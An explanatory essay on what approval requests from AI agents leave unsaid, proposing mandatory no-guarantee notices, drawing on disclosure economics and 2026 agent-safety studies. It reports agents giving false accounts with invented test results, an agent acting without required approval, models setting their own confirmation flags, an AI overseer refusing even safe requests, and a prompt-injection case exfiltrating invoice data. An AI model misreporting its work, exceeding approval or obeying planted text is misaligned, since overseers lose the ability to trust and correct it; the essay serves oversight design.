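# Making the absence of a guarantee visible to overseers of AI actions

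## What does an approval request leave unsaid?

An AI agent is a large language model that can act through tools. The model itself only produces text, so to act it writes a tool call, a short structured instruction such as "run this command" or "send this file". A second program, the harness, carries out the call and returns the result to the model. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how this loop can repeat hundreds of times in one session on the user's own machine, with all of the user's privileges.

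A tool call can delete data or move money, so most harnesses can pause before running one and send an approval request to an overseer. The request describes the proposed action, and the overseer decides whether to allow it. The overseer may be a person, usually the one who set the task, or another AI model. AI overseers are used largely because people cannot keep up with the number of requests.

Along with the proposed action, an approval request can include guarantees, which are checkable assurances, such as "tested" or "can be undone", backed by someone or something. It can also include a no-guarantee notice, which states explicitly that a named guarantee is missing, or it can leave the guarantee unmentioned. A design that makes absence visible prevents this omission by requiring either a guarantee or a no-guarantee notice for every item on a fixed list.

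### A change to a customer database

Suppose a manager at a mail-order company asks an agent to merge duplicate entries in the customer database. The agent writes a script, and the harness stops the script before it runs. The overseer sees the names of the script and the live database, and two buttons. Four guarantees would help the overseer decide whether to approve the script.

A request to run a database script may not say whether the agent has tested it on a copy. An overseer can tell little about a command's effect from its text. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard clean-and-rebuild command that deletes only temporary files in one project but deletes the source code and its whole history in another, because a file in the project defines what "clean" means. The paper's system, Caper, first runs each command in a sandbox with the network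 off and gives an AI overseer a short report of what changed. If the overseer blocks the command, Caper restores the earlier state. Such a test covers only what it could observe, so Caper's overseer has instructions that a command may still be unsafe even if the report shows it touching neither the network nor any passwords or keys. Testing the database script on last month's copy would miss any problems with customers who have registered since.

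"Can be undone" is a stronger promise than it sounds. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exact restoration: a full record of the prior state exists, the party responsible already has the authority to write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. A nightly backup of the customer database might meet the first requirement. But the manager doesn't meet the second if only the database administrator can restore the backup, and the third can't be met if the merge triggers emails to customers. Permission to run the script satisfies none of the three. Undoing an action can also erase later changes. In tests on a small database, Waghmare and Sufi found that dropping a table the agent had created could return the database to exactly its earlier state while erasing a row that someone had added in the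 meantime.

The third guarantee is that the action stays within the task. The manager asked for duplicates to be merged, so a script that also purges inactive customers goes too far. Sometimes the overstep can't be seen in the action itself. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who allows an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Malicious text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all pass inspection because the fault lies several steps earlier, in where the file came from.

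The last guarantee is verified authorisation, which is confirmation that a person with the right to order this change did order it. A line such as "the data team has agreed" is only a claim until the harness has checked it against, say, an approved ticket.

Each of the four can stand in one of three states: given, declared absent, or silent.

| Guarantee | Given | Declared absent |
|---|---|---|
| Tested on a copy | "Ran on yesterday's copy; log attached" | "Not tested on a copy" |
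| Can be undone | "Full backup taken; you can restore it yourself" | "No guarantee that this can be undone" |
| Within the task | "Changes only the records you marked as duplicates" | "Not checked against the task" |
| Authorisation verified | "Database owner's ticket confirmed" | "Authorisation not verified" |

In the silent state, the line is missing. When the absence of a guarantee is declared, the overseer learns that nobody vouches for this point. The action can still be right, since many sound changes run untested, and a guarantee that the request does give may be false or too narrow.

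The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard for connecting agents to outside tools, already has a field with these three states. A tool's developer can mark the tool as destructive, mark it as non-destructive, or leave the field out. Under the standard, an unmarked tool counts as destructive. But when Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) read the source code of 41 open-source applications and developer kits that connect models to such tools for *When Neither Side Confirms*, they found that in 39 of them the destructive marking made no difference to whether the software asked anyone for approval. By default, 32 had no approval step.

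Blanks are also common. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026), 1,626 of 2,766 tools (58.8%) carry no safety markings. The tools come from 194 servers, of which 72 mark every tool and 122 mark none. A blank therefore reflects the habits of whoever published the server and is hardly evidence about the particular tool. Filling in every field would still leave out information. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) studied the standard's vocabulary and its use across 98,291 tools, and found that the vocabulary cannot fully express any of the properties a recovery procedure needs, including whether anyone can compensate for an effect afterwards.

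### Five histories behind one blank

The overseer of the database change finds no mention of testing. The simplest explanation is that nobody ran a test, often because each party thought it was the other's job. Yao and colleagues quote the developer of one mapping tool who left confirmation off by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves", but most of the clients they examined do not gate those calls.

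A worse possibility is that the script did run on a copy and merged the wrong people, and the request left this out. Such omissions leave little trace, and there is no count of them, but Zhong and colleagues found a related problem in their collection of file-damage reports. Of the reports that recorded how the agent reacted to the harm, 11% described it giving a false account, including invented test results, and an agent that does this could also leave out a failure.

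The blank would have been harmless if the agent had asked only to count the duplicates, because there would have been nothing to undo. In Waghmare and Sufi's draft registry, 333 of 536 tools are in the lowest of five classes, which is for read-only tools.

The agent could also lose a standing instruction to mention the backup, because harnesses compress long sessions to fit the model's limited working context. In 28 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, an instruction from the user was lost along the way. Sometimes the agent does write "unverified", but a summary or memory note drops the word before the overseer reads it. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) measured this kind of loss in chains of models.

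A failed test is a reason to refuse, a missing test is a reason to ask for one, and a guarantee that does not apply calls for no response, but a blank looks the same in all three cases. Even "not tested" alone is somewhat ambiguous, since a careless agent might use it for a test that failed. The monitoring system of Hossain and colleagues separates missing evidence from failure by first checking whether its record of how a file came about is complete. It returns "violation" or "allowed" if the record is complete and "unknown" otherwise. In the cautious setting they tested, the system blocks both "unknown" and "violation", so the distinction matters mainly to someone deciding what to do next.

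### What overseers saw in 2026

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, catalogued 59 papers, 21 production agent systems and 26 security plugins as of April 2026. Fifteen of the 21 systems ask for approval while the agent runs. By default, ChatGPT Actions and the agent Manus show little more than a question asking whether to allow the action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows the raw command and, for file edits, the changed lines. A few products add a reason why the action might be risky. The most detailed displays accompany the rarest kinds of request, such as approval of a whole plan, while the great majority of production prompts show one line of raw command. For the customer database, such a line would give no information about any of the four guarantees. Eight of the papers propose trust labels, which record how far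 a data source or tool deserves trust, but none of the 21 systems has them.

Wang and colleagues draw the broader conclusion that agent security is fundamentally a problem of interaction between agents and people. Their best argument is that no model, however capable, can recover a boundary the user never stated. "Fix this bug," for example, does not settle which files are off limits. They add that an AI overseer is vulnerable to the same planted instructions as the agent it checks. They also treat the market as a natural experiment, since none of the 21 products relied on a model to infer the user's intent and check the agent's actions against it.

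The market argument is the weakest of these. Low adoption may only mean that a method is new, and AI overseers were already making decisions in deployed products within weeks of the survey. The missing-information argument is much stronger, and it applies to both human and AI overseers, because an AI model that reads only a bare command is missing the same facts as the manager.

The evidence on AI overseers comes from *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), which reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The commercial agents tended either to prompt the user often or to hand decisions to a model whose workings the user could barely see or control. With the Claude chatbot set to "Needs approval", Michael and Roesner watched it create an email draft without asking, while the browser's log recorded that the call required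 no approval. They reproduced this at least three times. A user who had chosen that setting would naturally take the lack of a request to mean that nothing had happened yet. The academic proposals do not obviously help with the content of requests. Michael and Roesner could classify all 21 by how users state their rules, how the system translates them and how it enforces them, without needing a category for what an approval request shows.

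The best source on the consequences is a collection of 290 public reports, dating from February 2024 to March 2026, that Zhong and colleagues assembled. Some describe damage that agents did to users' files, and others describe attacks or weaknesses that could lead to it. Model errors were a cause in 168 reports, limits of the harness in 218, and user review in 105, with many reports having more than one cause. Users had switched on automatic approval in 80 cases, and in 31 the prompt gave them too little information to judge the action. One prompt showed a routine-looking command to run a setup script, and approving it authorised whatever code the script contained. Another, from OpenAI's coding agent Codex, showed a dense chain of shell commands that only replaced one word in one file. Where a report gave enough detail to judge, 40% of the harms were at least partly irreversible.

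People post about disasters, not uneventful sessions, so these figures don't measure how often approval fails in ordinary use. They do show that the reviewer often saw the command but not what it would do.

Overseers seem to want more than approval requests give them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 130 (64%) said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. Developers who reviewed code carefully were not significantly less likely to do this, but those who inspected the changed lines did it less often for four of the riskier kinds. Asked what would persuade them to give agents more freedom, more than half of those who answered wanted agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. One wanted the agent to "clearly explain what it changed before asking me to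 approve it". These are self-reports from a volunteer sample, and they are more reliable evidence of what developers want than of what effect it would have.

### Telling good judgement from mere caution

Whether a fuller request improves decisions is an empirical matter, and it needs two numbers. The unsafe approval rate is the share of actions that should be refused which the overseer approves. The legitimate approval rate is the share of acceptable actions which the overseer approves. Hossain and colleagues report the two together because an interface can lower the first simply by making people reject everything. Subtracting gives a single figure:

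approval gap = legitimate approval rate − unsafe approval rate

An overseer who always decides correctly has a gap of 100 percentage points. One who tosses a coin or approves everything has a gap of about zero.

In this hypothetical example, an overseer faces 100 unsafe and 100 legitimate requests, and a new request format might change the outcome in several ways. All the numbers are invented.

| Overseer's behaviour | Unsafe approved | Legitimate approved | Approval gap |
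|---|---|---|---|
| Old format | 40% | 90% | 50 points |
| Refuses every second request that it used to approve | 20% | 45% | 25 points |
| Refuses 20 more of each kind | 20% | 70% | 50 points |
| Picks out the unsafe requests better | 20% | 88% | 68 points |
| Refuses everything | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

Three of the new behaviours halve the unsafe approval rate, so all three would look successful in a study that reported only this rate, but only one of them involves better judgement. Something like the bottom row happened in one of Hu's experiments, where an AI overseer that saw the word "unverified" approved almost none of the risky requests and none of the safe ones.

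When unsafe requests are rare, blanket caution blocks more legitimate requests for each unsafe one it stops. If 10 requests in 1,000 are unsafe, the overseer under the old format approves 4 of them and refuses 99 legitimate ones. Refusing 20 more in every 100 of each kind would stop 2 more unsafe actions and block 198 more legitimate requests. That may still be worthwhile if the 2 actions would have destroyed a customer database. The approval gap counts both kinds of error equally, which real organisations seldom do, so it should be reported alongside the two rates rather than in place of them.

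Better judgement helps only if the overseer has the relevant information. Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 dangerous tasks, each paired with a safe twin that had the same request and the same command and differed only in the code that the command triggers. An overseer who reads only the request and the command cannot tell the twins apart, so its approval gap on these pairs is zero apart from chance, however careful it is. When the overseer had a report of the observed effects, harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, compared with at least 35.3% under six existing systems. With that report, the overseer blocked the key command in only 1.0% of the safe twins.

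## Why is silence not read as a warning?

A suspicious overseer could treat every blank in an approval request as bad news. If the script had passed a test, the AI would surely have mentioned it, so when the request mentions no test, the script probably hasn't passed one. Economists worked out a strict version of this reasoning around 1980. Where their assumptions hold, no rule against silence is needed, because people already treat silence as the worst possible answer. In experiments, though, people are much less suspicious than the theory requires.

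### How silence comes to mean "worst"

The argument goes back mainly to papers that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published in 1981. Suppose a seller's product has a quality from 1 to 5, with each number equally likely. The seller knows the number and can either prove it or keep quiet. The buyer tries to guess the number correctly, while the seller wants that guess to be as high as possible.

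If every seller kept quiet, the buyer's best guess would be the average, 3. Sellers with a 5 would do better by revealing it, so they do. The remaining silent sellers average 2.5, so those with a 4 reveal theirs too. The average then falls to 2, which leads sellers with a 3 to reveal, and then to 1.5, which leads sellers with a 2 to reveal. Only sellers with a 1 have nothing to gain, so a buyer should take silence to mean 1. Economists call this process unravelling.

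Markets often fail to unravel. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) points out that most restaurants don't post their hygiene grades unless they have to, even when the city sends them a card to put on the door. In the theory of unraveling, diners should assume that a restaurant without a card has the worst grade, so every restaurant with a better one should display it.

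The argument works only if several conditions all hold. The seller must know the quality, and the buyer must know that the seller knows it. Buyers must be able to verify any claim, so that a seller whose quality is 2 can't claim a 4. Proof must cost little. Every seller must want buyers to guess the highest quality possible. Buyers must know the range of qualities and follow every step of the reasoning, and sellers must expect them to do so.

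An AI agent may well fail the condition that senders know their own quality. The agent that wrote the database script, for example, may have no information about whether the script merges the wrong customers. Even a perfectly logical reader should then interpret silence differently. Suppose there are ten senders. Five don't know their number and so can't report it, while the other five know theirs and hold one number each from 1 to 5. The informed senders with 1 and 2 can now stay silent and be mistaken for uninformed ones. The seven silent senders have an expected total of 18 (five times 3, plus 1, plus 2), an average of about 2.6. The informed sender with a 3 still gains by reporting it and the one with a 2 doesn't, so the unravelling stops there. Silence is now only slightly worse than the overall average of 3, so an overseer who reads nothing into it is nearly right.

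A no-guarantee notice requires much less knowledge. Even if nobody knows whether the script is safe, the harness can check whether a test log exists.

The theory's other conditions are also doubtful. An agent can write "tested" without having run a test, as some did in the file-damage reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, so claims are verifiable only if the harness checks them. Testing on a copy takes time and computing power, so a sound script may go untested. The theory also assumes that the sender is trying to make a good impression. Training that rewards finished tasks might lead an agent to do this, but an omission caused by the harness compressing a long session has no motive and isn't evidence about the quality of the work.

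### Guessing a hidden number

Economists can test separately whether readers draw the right conclusion from silence, by building a setting where all the other conditions hold. Jin, Luca and Martin did this with 324 people in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. In each of 45 rounds, the computer paired a sender with a receiver and showed the sender a secret number from 1 to 5. The sender could report the number truthfully or skip the report, which left the message area on the receiver's screen blank. The receiver then guessed the number, in steps of one half. Receivers earned more when their guesses were accurate, and senders earned more when the receiver guessed high. Everyone knew that the five numbers were equally likely and that a blank could only mean the sender had chosen not to report.

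At the top of the scale, senders behaved much as the theory predicts, reporting about 95% of 4s and 5s and more than 80% of 3s. But they reported only 44.5% of 2s, while the theory predicts that they would report all of them. They reported 11% of 1s.

Participants played in three groups. The first kept the same role throughout and never learned the hidden numbers. The second also got no feedback but switched roles at random. The third also switched roles, and after every round the screen showed them the true number, whether the sender had reported it, the receiver's guess and their own payoff.

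| | No feedback, fixed roles | No feedback, changing roles | Feedback, changing roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 114 | 120 | 90 |
| Share of 2s reported | 42.0% | 42.6% | 50.2% |
| Average guess after silence | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |
| True average after silence | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Average guess, last 15 rounds | 2.18 | 2.09 | 1.50 |
| True average, last 15 rounds | 1.59 | 1.67 | 1.46 |

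Without feedback, receivers guessed about half a point too high when senders stayed silent. The right benchmark is the true average of about 1.7 or 1.8, because a guess of 1 would have been too low for the senders they actually faced. Receivers did treat silence as bad news, since they guessed below 3, the average of all the numbers. But their guesses were still high enough that a sender with a 2 got a higher guess, on average, by hiding the number than by reporting it.

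Receivers in the two groups without feedback afterwards estimated that senders had reported a 2 about 27% of the time, so they imagined many more 2s behind the blanks than there were. Jin and colleagues had some participants play one more round for ten times the money, but the receivers still lost about the same share of their possible earnings. Playing both roles didn't correct the mistake either, as many people who shrewdly hid low numbers as senders were too trusting as receivers.

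Feedback after every round did work. Receivers who saw that they had guessed too high guessed lower the next time they saw a blank, and by the last 15 rounds their error had shrunk to about 0.03. They seem to have learned what to guess without learning why, because they still greatly underestimated how often senders reported a 2 (they estimated 32%, and the true figure was 50%).

A summary of the statistics helped much less. The researchers wrote in an early account for the economics site VoxEU that receivers guessed better after being told how often senders had reported each number. The 2018 revision of the paper found no such benefit. Receivers who had played without feedback guessed 2.13 on average in the five rounds before they saw the figures and 2.17 in the five rounds after. The final version (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes receivers as insufficiently sceptical "in the absence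 of repeated feedback".

Overseers seldom get feedback this good. If the manager refuses the database script, nobody finds out what it would have done. If the manager approves it and it merges the records of two people called J. Smith, the error may surface weeks later in a complaint that nobody connects with the approval. And because most untested scripts probably do no harm, a manager who approves one will usually conclude that it was fine.

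Most of the participants were undergraduates guessing numbers, and Jin and colleagues warn against assuming that the effect would be the same size in other settings. The direction of the effect is more interesting, because these receivers knew for certain that every blank was deliberate, and few settings would give them more reason to be suspicious.

### Films that critics did not see

Film studios usually show a film to critics before it opens, but they withhold some films, which tend to be poor. Moviegoers who reasoned like the buyer in the theory would expect a withheld film to be poor, so it would earn no more than an equally bad film with reviews. In *To Review or Not to Review?*, Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012) studied 1,303 widely released films and found that withholding was associated with 10 to 30% more US box-office revenue, after controlling for quality.

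Other patterns in the data suggest that audiences expected withheld films to be better than they were. A follow-up paper, *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2013), reports that fans rated withheld films about half a point lower, on a ten-point scale, than comparable films that critics had seen in advance. The revenue advantage was also weaker in Mexico, where films typically open after the American reviews are out. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo favour the explanation that people take only a few steps of the unravelling argument. If film quality runs evenly from 0 to 100, someone who takes no steps assumes that a withheld film is average, at 50. Someone who takes one step realises that studios would then withhold everything below 50, and guesses 25. Reaching the theory's answer of 0 takes many more steps.

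The film evidence is weaker than the laboratory evidence because studios choose which films to withhold. A terrible film with a wonderful trailer might do well because of the trailer, not the missing reviews. Brown and colleagues argue against this explanation because withheld films with heavy marketing tended to earn less, but they say they haven't shown cause and effect. The result also depends heavily on the period. Opening-weekend revenue was about 35% higher for withheld films in 2006–2009 but only about 6% higher in 2000–2005, and chance could easily produce a 6% difference.

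Some people may also simply not notice the silence, rather than misjudge it. Brown and colleagues suspect that many moviegoers don't know whether critics saw a film in advance.

### Blanks that nobody notices

People tend to judge a product from the facts in front of them and give too little weight to missing ones. The psychologists David Sanbonmatsu, Frank Kardes and colleagues have studied this failure since the early 1990s under the name omission neglect. After reading about only a few of a camera's good features, people can form an opinion almost as firm as a full description would produce. People are better at spotting a gap when they know the subject well, have just seen a fuller description of a rival product, or have been warned that something is missing.

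The receivers in the number game saw a blank box, knew exactly what belonged in it and still guessed too high. An overseer who reads "Run merge_customers on live database" has a different problem, because the request contains no blank box to show that something is missing. It looks complete unless the overseer happens to wonder whether there is a backup. Browser makers had the same problem with the padlock icon, whose absence many users failed to notice.

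The two errors call for somewhat different remedies. Listing the four guarantees with blank spaces beside them would address omission neglect, since the overseer could see the gaps, but the overseer would still have to guess what the gaps mean. A no-guarantee notice addresses both errors, at least for a person who reads it. All this evidence concerns people, and an AI overseer may treat a blank differently.

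### How labels elsewhere make a blank look sound

Unlabeled items can also seem more credible when items around them are labeled. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, found this with warnings on political headlines and showed that it can be logical to infer credibility from a missing warning.

In an invented example, 50 of 100 headlines are true and 50 are false. Fact-checkers check 40% of each kind, make no mistakes, and put a warning on the 20 false headlines they find. The 80 headlines without a warning include all 50 true ones and only 30 false ones, so the chance that an unlabelled headline is true rises from 50% to 62.5%. In the researchers' model, a similar increase occurs whatever the reader believes about the share of true headlines, the amount of checking and the rate of mistakes. The increase disappears if the checkers also label the headlines they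 have verified, because a headline without a label is then one they haven't checked. In the example, the chance that it is true goes back to 50%.

In the first experiment, 5,271 people rated 12 true and 12 false headlines. Some participants saw no labels, while others saw "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on half of the false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the warning lowered the perceived accuracy of labeled headlines from 0.220 to 0.187. The perceived accuracy of false headlines without the warning rose from 0.220 to 0.229. Both effects are tiny, perhaps because the label was easy to miss.

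In a second experiment, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing. When no headlines were stamped, participants would consider sharing 29.8% of the false ones. When three-quarters of the false headlines carried a red "FALSE" stamp, participants would consider sharing 16.1% of the stamped ones and 36.2% of the unstamped false ones. At these rates, stamping fewer than about a third of false headlines would increase the sharing of false headlines overall. Pennycook and colleagues add that unstamped headlines might get a smaller boost where people believe that most headlines go unchecked.

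Another group in the same experiment also saw "TRUE" stamps on three-quarters of the true headlines. The boost disappeared in this group, and participants would consider sharing only 26.9% of the unstamped false headlines. The share of people who thought an unstamped headline had passed a check fell from 38.3% to 16.0%.

Explaining a one-sided labeling scheme can't remove the ambiguity built into it. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes the implied truth effect as one that survives explanations of the labels. It did survive in the second experiment, but the explanation there gave people a good reason to trust unstamped headlines, because the group that saw only "FALSE" stamps was told that headlines found to be true would carry no stamp.

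The effect has a more recent parallel in labels for AI-generated images. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 1,354 people 24 social media posts, half with AI-generated images and half with human-made ones, with true and false claims in each half. An "AI-Generated" label describes how an image was made, not whether the claim beside it is true. Yet when labels were used, people were more likely to believe false claims beside human-made images and less likely to believe true claims beside AI-generated ones. A standard measure of how well they told true claims from false ones fell slightly, from 0.47 to 0.41. People treated the label as evidence about the claim, and an overseer might similarly treat "Full backup taken" as evidence about testing, which the request doesn't mention.

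This spillover doesn't always occur, however. In India, Brazil and the United Kingdom, correcting some posts had no effect on belief in uncorrected posts, whether true or false. A correction on one post may not suggest that anyone has checked the others, whereas a labelling scheme does. Pennycook and colleagues asked paid online participants, who saw only headlines, what they would share, so the effect on a real platform could be larger or smaller.

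The headline experiments are a reason not to flag only some of the missing guarantees in an approval request. If the harness adds a notice about the missing backup but has no rule about testing, the overseer may assume that a problem with testing would also have triggered a notice. The experiments don't quite test a no-guarantee notice, though. "Not tested on a copy" means that nobody checked, so the closest equivalent would be a headline stamped "UNCHECKED". The experiments instead used a "FALSE" stamp, which means that someone checked and found a fault, and left unchecked headlines blank.

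### What a blank is worth in the database example

Overseers can use Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to work out how suspicious to be of a blank. Suppose they receive 1,000 requests to run database scripts (all numbers are invented). Of these scripts, 600 have passed a test on a copy, and 2% of them, or 12, still do harm on the live database. The other 400 never ran on a copy, and 20% of them, or 80, do harm. Before reading anything about testing, an overseer should put the risk at 92 in 1,000, or 9.2%.

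Mentioning the test is optional, and the agent mentions it for half of the tested scripts. That leaves 700 silent requests, of which 400 are for untested scripts and 300 are for tested ones. 80 of the untested scripts and 6 of the tested ones are harmful, which makes 86 in total.

P(harm | silence) = P(silence | harm) × P(harm) ÷ P(silence)

= (86/92) × 0.092 ÷ 0.70 = 12.3%

So silence should raise a perfectly rational overseer's estimate of the risk only from 9.2% to 12.3%. If every request must carry either the guarantee or the notice "Not tested on a copy", the silent group splits between the two. The risk is then 20% (80 in 400) for requests with the notice and 2% for requests with the guarantee.

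How much silence means depends on a habit of the agent that the overseer usually can't observe:

| Tested scripts whose requests mention the test | Silent requests | Harmful scripts among them | Risk given silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 92 | 9.2% |
| Half | 700 | 86 | 12.3% |
| 90% | 460 | about 81 | 17.7% |
| All | 400 | 80 | 20.0% |

In the bottom row, silence is as informative as the notice, which is a small example of unravelling. But the overseer has to know that the agent never forgets to mention a test, and a small lapse in this habit changes what every silence means. With a required statement, the risk given a notice is 20% in every row.

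A one-sided scheme produces the implied truth effect here too. Suppose requests never mention successful tests, but the harness flags half of the untested scripts. The 800 requests without a flag then contain 52 harmful scripts, 12 tested and 40 untested, a risk of 6.5%. The 200 unflagged untested scripts now look safer than they would if nothing were flagged, although one in five of them is still harmful.

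The effect on decisions depends on how much risk the overseer will accept. An overseer who refuses anything with a risk above 15% approves every request when mentioning the test is optional, so the approval gap is zero. When the statement is required, the same overseer refuses the 400 untested scripts. The unsafe approval rate then falls to 13% and the legitimate approval rate to 65%, an approval gap of about 52 points.

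A stricter overseer, who refuses anything above 10%, at first refuses all 700 silent requests. The unsafe approval rate is only 6.5%, but the legitimate approval rate is 32%, a gap of about 26 points. Once the statement is compulsory, this overseer makes the same decisions as the more lenient one, and the gap doubles. The unsafe approval rate also doubles, to 13%, because the overseer now approves 300 tested scripts whose requests used to be silent, and 6 of those scripts do harm.

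## How can a system force an agent to say "no guarantee"?

A statement is compulsory only if something happens when it is missing. When an agent asks to run a script on the customer database and leaves out the line about testing, the harness must handle the request in one of four basic ways.

| Rule | What happens to a request with no line about testing |
|---|---|
| Ignore the blank | The overseer gets the request as it is |
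| Assume the worst | The harness treats the script as untested |
| Reject the request | The harness sends it back until the agent fills in the line |
| Fill from records | The harness looks for a test log and writes the line itself |

### What the four rules cost

Ignoring the blank costs nothing to build, but the overseer has to guess what silence means, which people do badly.

A system can assume the worst without the agent's cooperation. Yao and colleagues trace the principle of assuming the worst to a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, who called it a fail-safe default. Yao and colleagues also calculated what would happen if applications followed it when connecting to MCP tools. They paired 269 destructive tools with each of 25 applications and found that 60.7% of the pairs had no human approval step under current defaults. If every application asked the user about any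 tool without a "safe" marking, that share would fall to 5.4%. Users would also get many more prompts. For tools that an automatic search had wrongly flagged as destructive, the share of pairs in which the user gets a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

The remaining 5.4% are destructive tools marked "safe". The main weakness of assuming the worst is that it applies only to blank fields and accepts any filled-in value, so a tool carelessly marked "safe" is treated as safer than one whose field was honestly left blank. Many entries may not even reflect a decision about the particular tool. In Trofimov and Novikov's survey of 98,291 tools, 61.7% had all four safety fields filled in, but one publisher accounted for 44,227 of the tools and filled in every field on all of them. Without that publisher, the figure was 30.3%.

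Fields get filled in when a system rejects requests that leave them blank. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* found that all 2,766 tools followed the rules for describing their inputs, which is required, but more than half had no safety markings, which are optional. This difference probably overstates the effect of requiring a field, since a tool is hard to use without a description of its inputs.

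The drawback is that work stops. Yao and colleagues also considered a case where destructive tools refuse to run unless the user answers a question from the tool's server. No destructive tool would then run without approval, but 71.0% of the pairs would end in a refusal, mostly because the application has no way to show the question.

A harness that rejects blanks can check that an entry exists, but not that it is true. In one trial, Yao and colleagues built a tool that would delete a note only if the call included a confirmation flag. Of the six programs where they tried it, one rejected the call because no user was there to approve it. In the other five, the model set the flag itself. This did no harm because the user had asked for the deletion, but the flag didn't show that the user had confirmed it. The harness must also accept "none" as an entry. If it accepts only "tested", an agent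 with an untested script must either give up or lie.

A system that fills the field from records doesn't have to rely on the agent's honesty. StackOne's *MCP Tool Annotations* (2026) describes a commercial version, in which the company's platform generates each tool's safety markings from a stored description of what the action does. The drawback is the engineering work, because every guarantee needs its own source, such as a test log, a backup system or a ticket system.

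Records also cover only what passed through the system that keeps them. If a developer tested the database script by hand, the harness will wrongly report that no test took place. Yao and colleagues found a similar gap when they extended the calculation about refusing tools to all 41 programs in their study. In 14.4% of the pairs, the tool would refuse an action the user had already approved in the application's own prompt, because the server has no access to that prompt.

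The best arrangement is probably for the harness to fill in whatever its records support, treat the agent's own assurances as claims, and write a no-guarantee notice for everything else. The agent then never has to state that a guarantee is missing, and the system needs to reject only requests too garbled to process.

### A request with no blanks

Here is what the harness might store for the database request:

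```yaml
action: run merge_customers.sql on the live customer database
covers: 7f3a9c                 # fingerprint of this exact script
guarantees:
  tested_on_copy:
    status: none
    reason: not_attempted
  can_be_undone:
    status: given
    evidence: backups/customers-0200
  within_task:
    status: none
    reason: cannot_check
  authorisation_verified:
    status: none
    reason: claimed_unchecked
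    evidence: messages/118     # "the data team has agreed"
```

Only a few values are legal:

| Field | Permitted values | When required |
|---|---|---|
| Status | given, none, not_applicable | Always |
| Reason | not_attempted, failed, claimed_unchecked, no_record, cannot_check | When the status is "none" |
| Evidence | A link to a log, backup, ticket or message | When the status is "given" or the reason is "failed" |

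The harness would turn these values into ordinary sentences for the overseer, such as "Not tested on a copy: nobody has run a test."

The reasons distinguish cases that a blank would not, such as a failed test and a missing one. Trofimov and Novikov argue that a tool's description should distinguish between established, assumed and unknown properties. In this schema, an established property is marked "given". An assumed one is marked "none" with the reason "claimed_unchecked", however confident the agent sounds, and an unknown one is marked "none" with the reason "no_record".

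The fingerprint is a short code computed from the script's contents, so changing the script changes the fingerprint. Without it, an agent could test one version and run another, perhaps innocently after fixing a small bug. If the fingerprint in the test log doesn't match the script being run, the harness sets the testing line back to "none".

"Not applicable" is the easiest value to abuse because it removes a warning without requiring evidence. Only the harness should be able to set it, using a fixed rule. For example, a rule could say that an action that only reads data has nothing to undo.

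Software can also fail to record whether a publisher filled in a marking or left it blank. The MCP library documented in Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* stores the "destructive" marking as true, false or empty. The one in Docs.rs' *Struct ToolAnnotations* stores only true or false, and defaults to true. A program that uses the second library can't distinguish a tool whose publisher declared it destructive from one whose publisher wrote nothing. That is harmless if the program only treats both tools as destructive, but an approval request built from the same data might lead the overseer to believe that the publisher had issued a warning when nobody had.

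### The weakest-input rule

Agents work in chains, with each step using the results of earlier ones, so a guarantee about the last step can hide a gap further back. The remedy is to let a result be only as well guaranteed as its weakest input. Writing 1 for "given" and 0 for "none":

status of result = min(status of the step itself, status of every input)

Suppose the merge script has now passed its test and works from a list of duplicates the agent made in an earlier step.

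| Step | Tested itself? | Status of input | Status of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Export the customer records | 1 | No input | 1 |
| 2. List the likely duplicates | 0 | 1 | min(0, 1) = 0 |
| 3. Merge the records on the list | 1 | 0 | min(1, 0) = 0 |

If the harness looked only at step 3, the request would read "Ran on yesterday's copy; log attached". This would be true but misleading, because the test showed that the script correctly merges whatever is on the list but didn't check the list itself. Under the weakest-input rule, the request reads "Not fully tested: nobody has checked the list of duplicates from step 2" and links to that step.

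Fresh evidence can raise the status again. If the manager checks the list and the harness records this, the status of steps 2 and 3 becomes 1. Testing the whole chain by inspecting the merged customers would also raise the status, but restating the result in a confident summary never should. The harness needs to carry the status as data alongside each file, because words like "unverified" tend to drop out when one model summarises another's work.

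The rule sets an upper limit but doesn't prove that the result is sound. If each of three steps is 95% likely to be right, the minimum is 95%, but the chance that all three are right is only about 86% if their errors are independent (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). Sound steps can also produce an unsound result. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent with a 1,500-euro travel budget that books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, but the total of 1,600 euros exceeds the budget.

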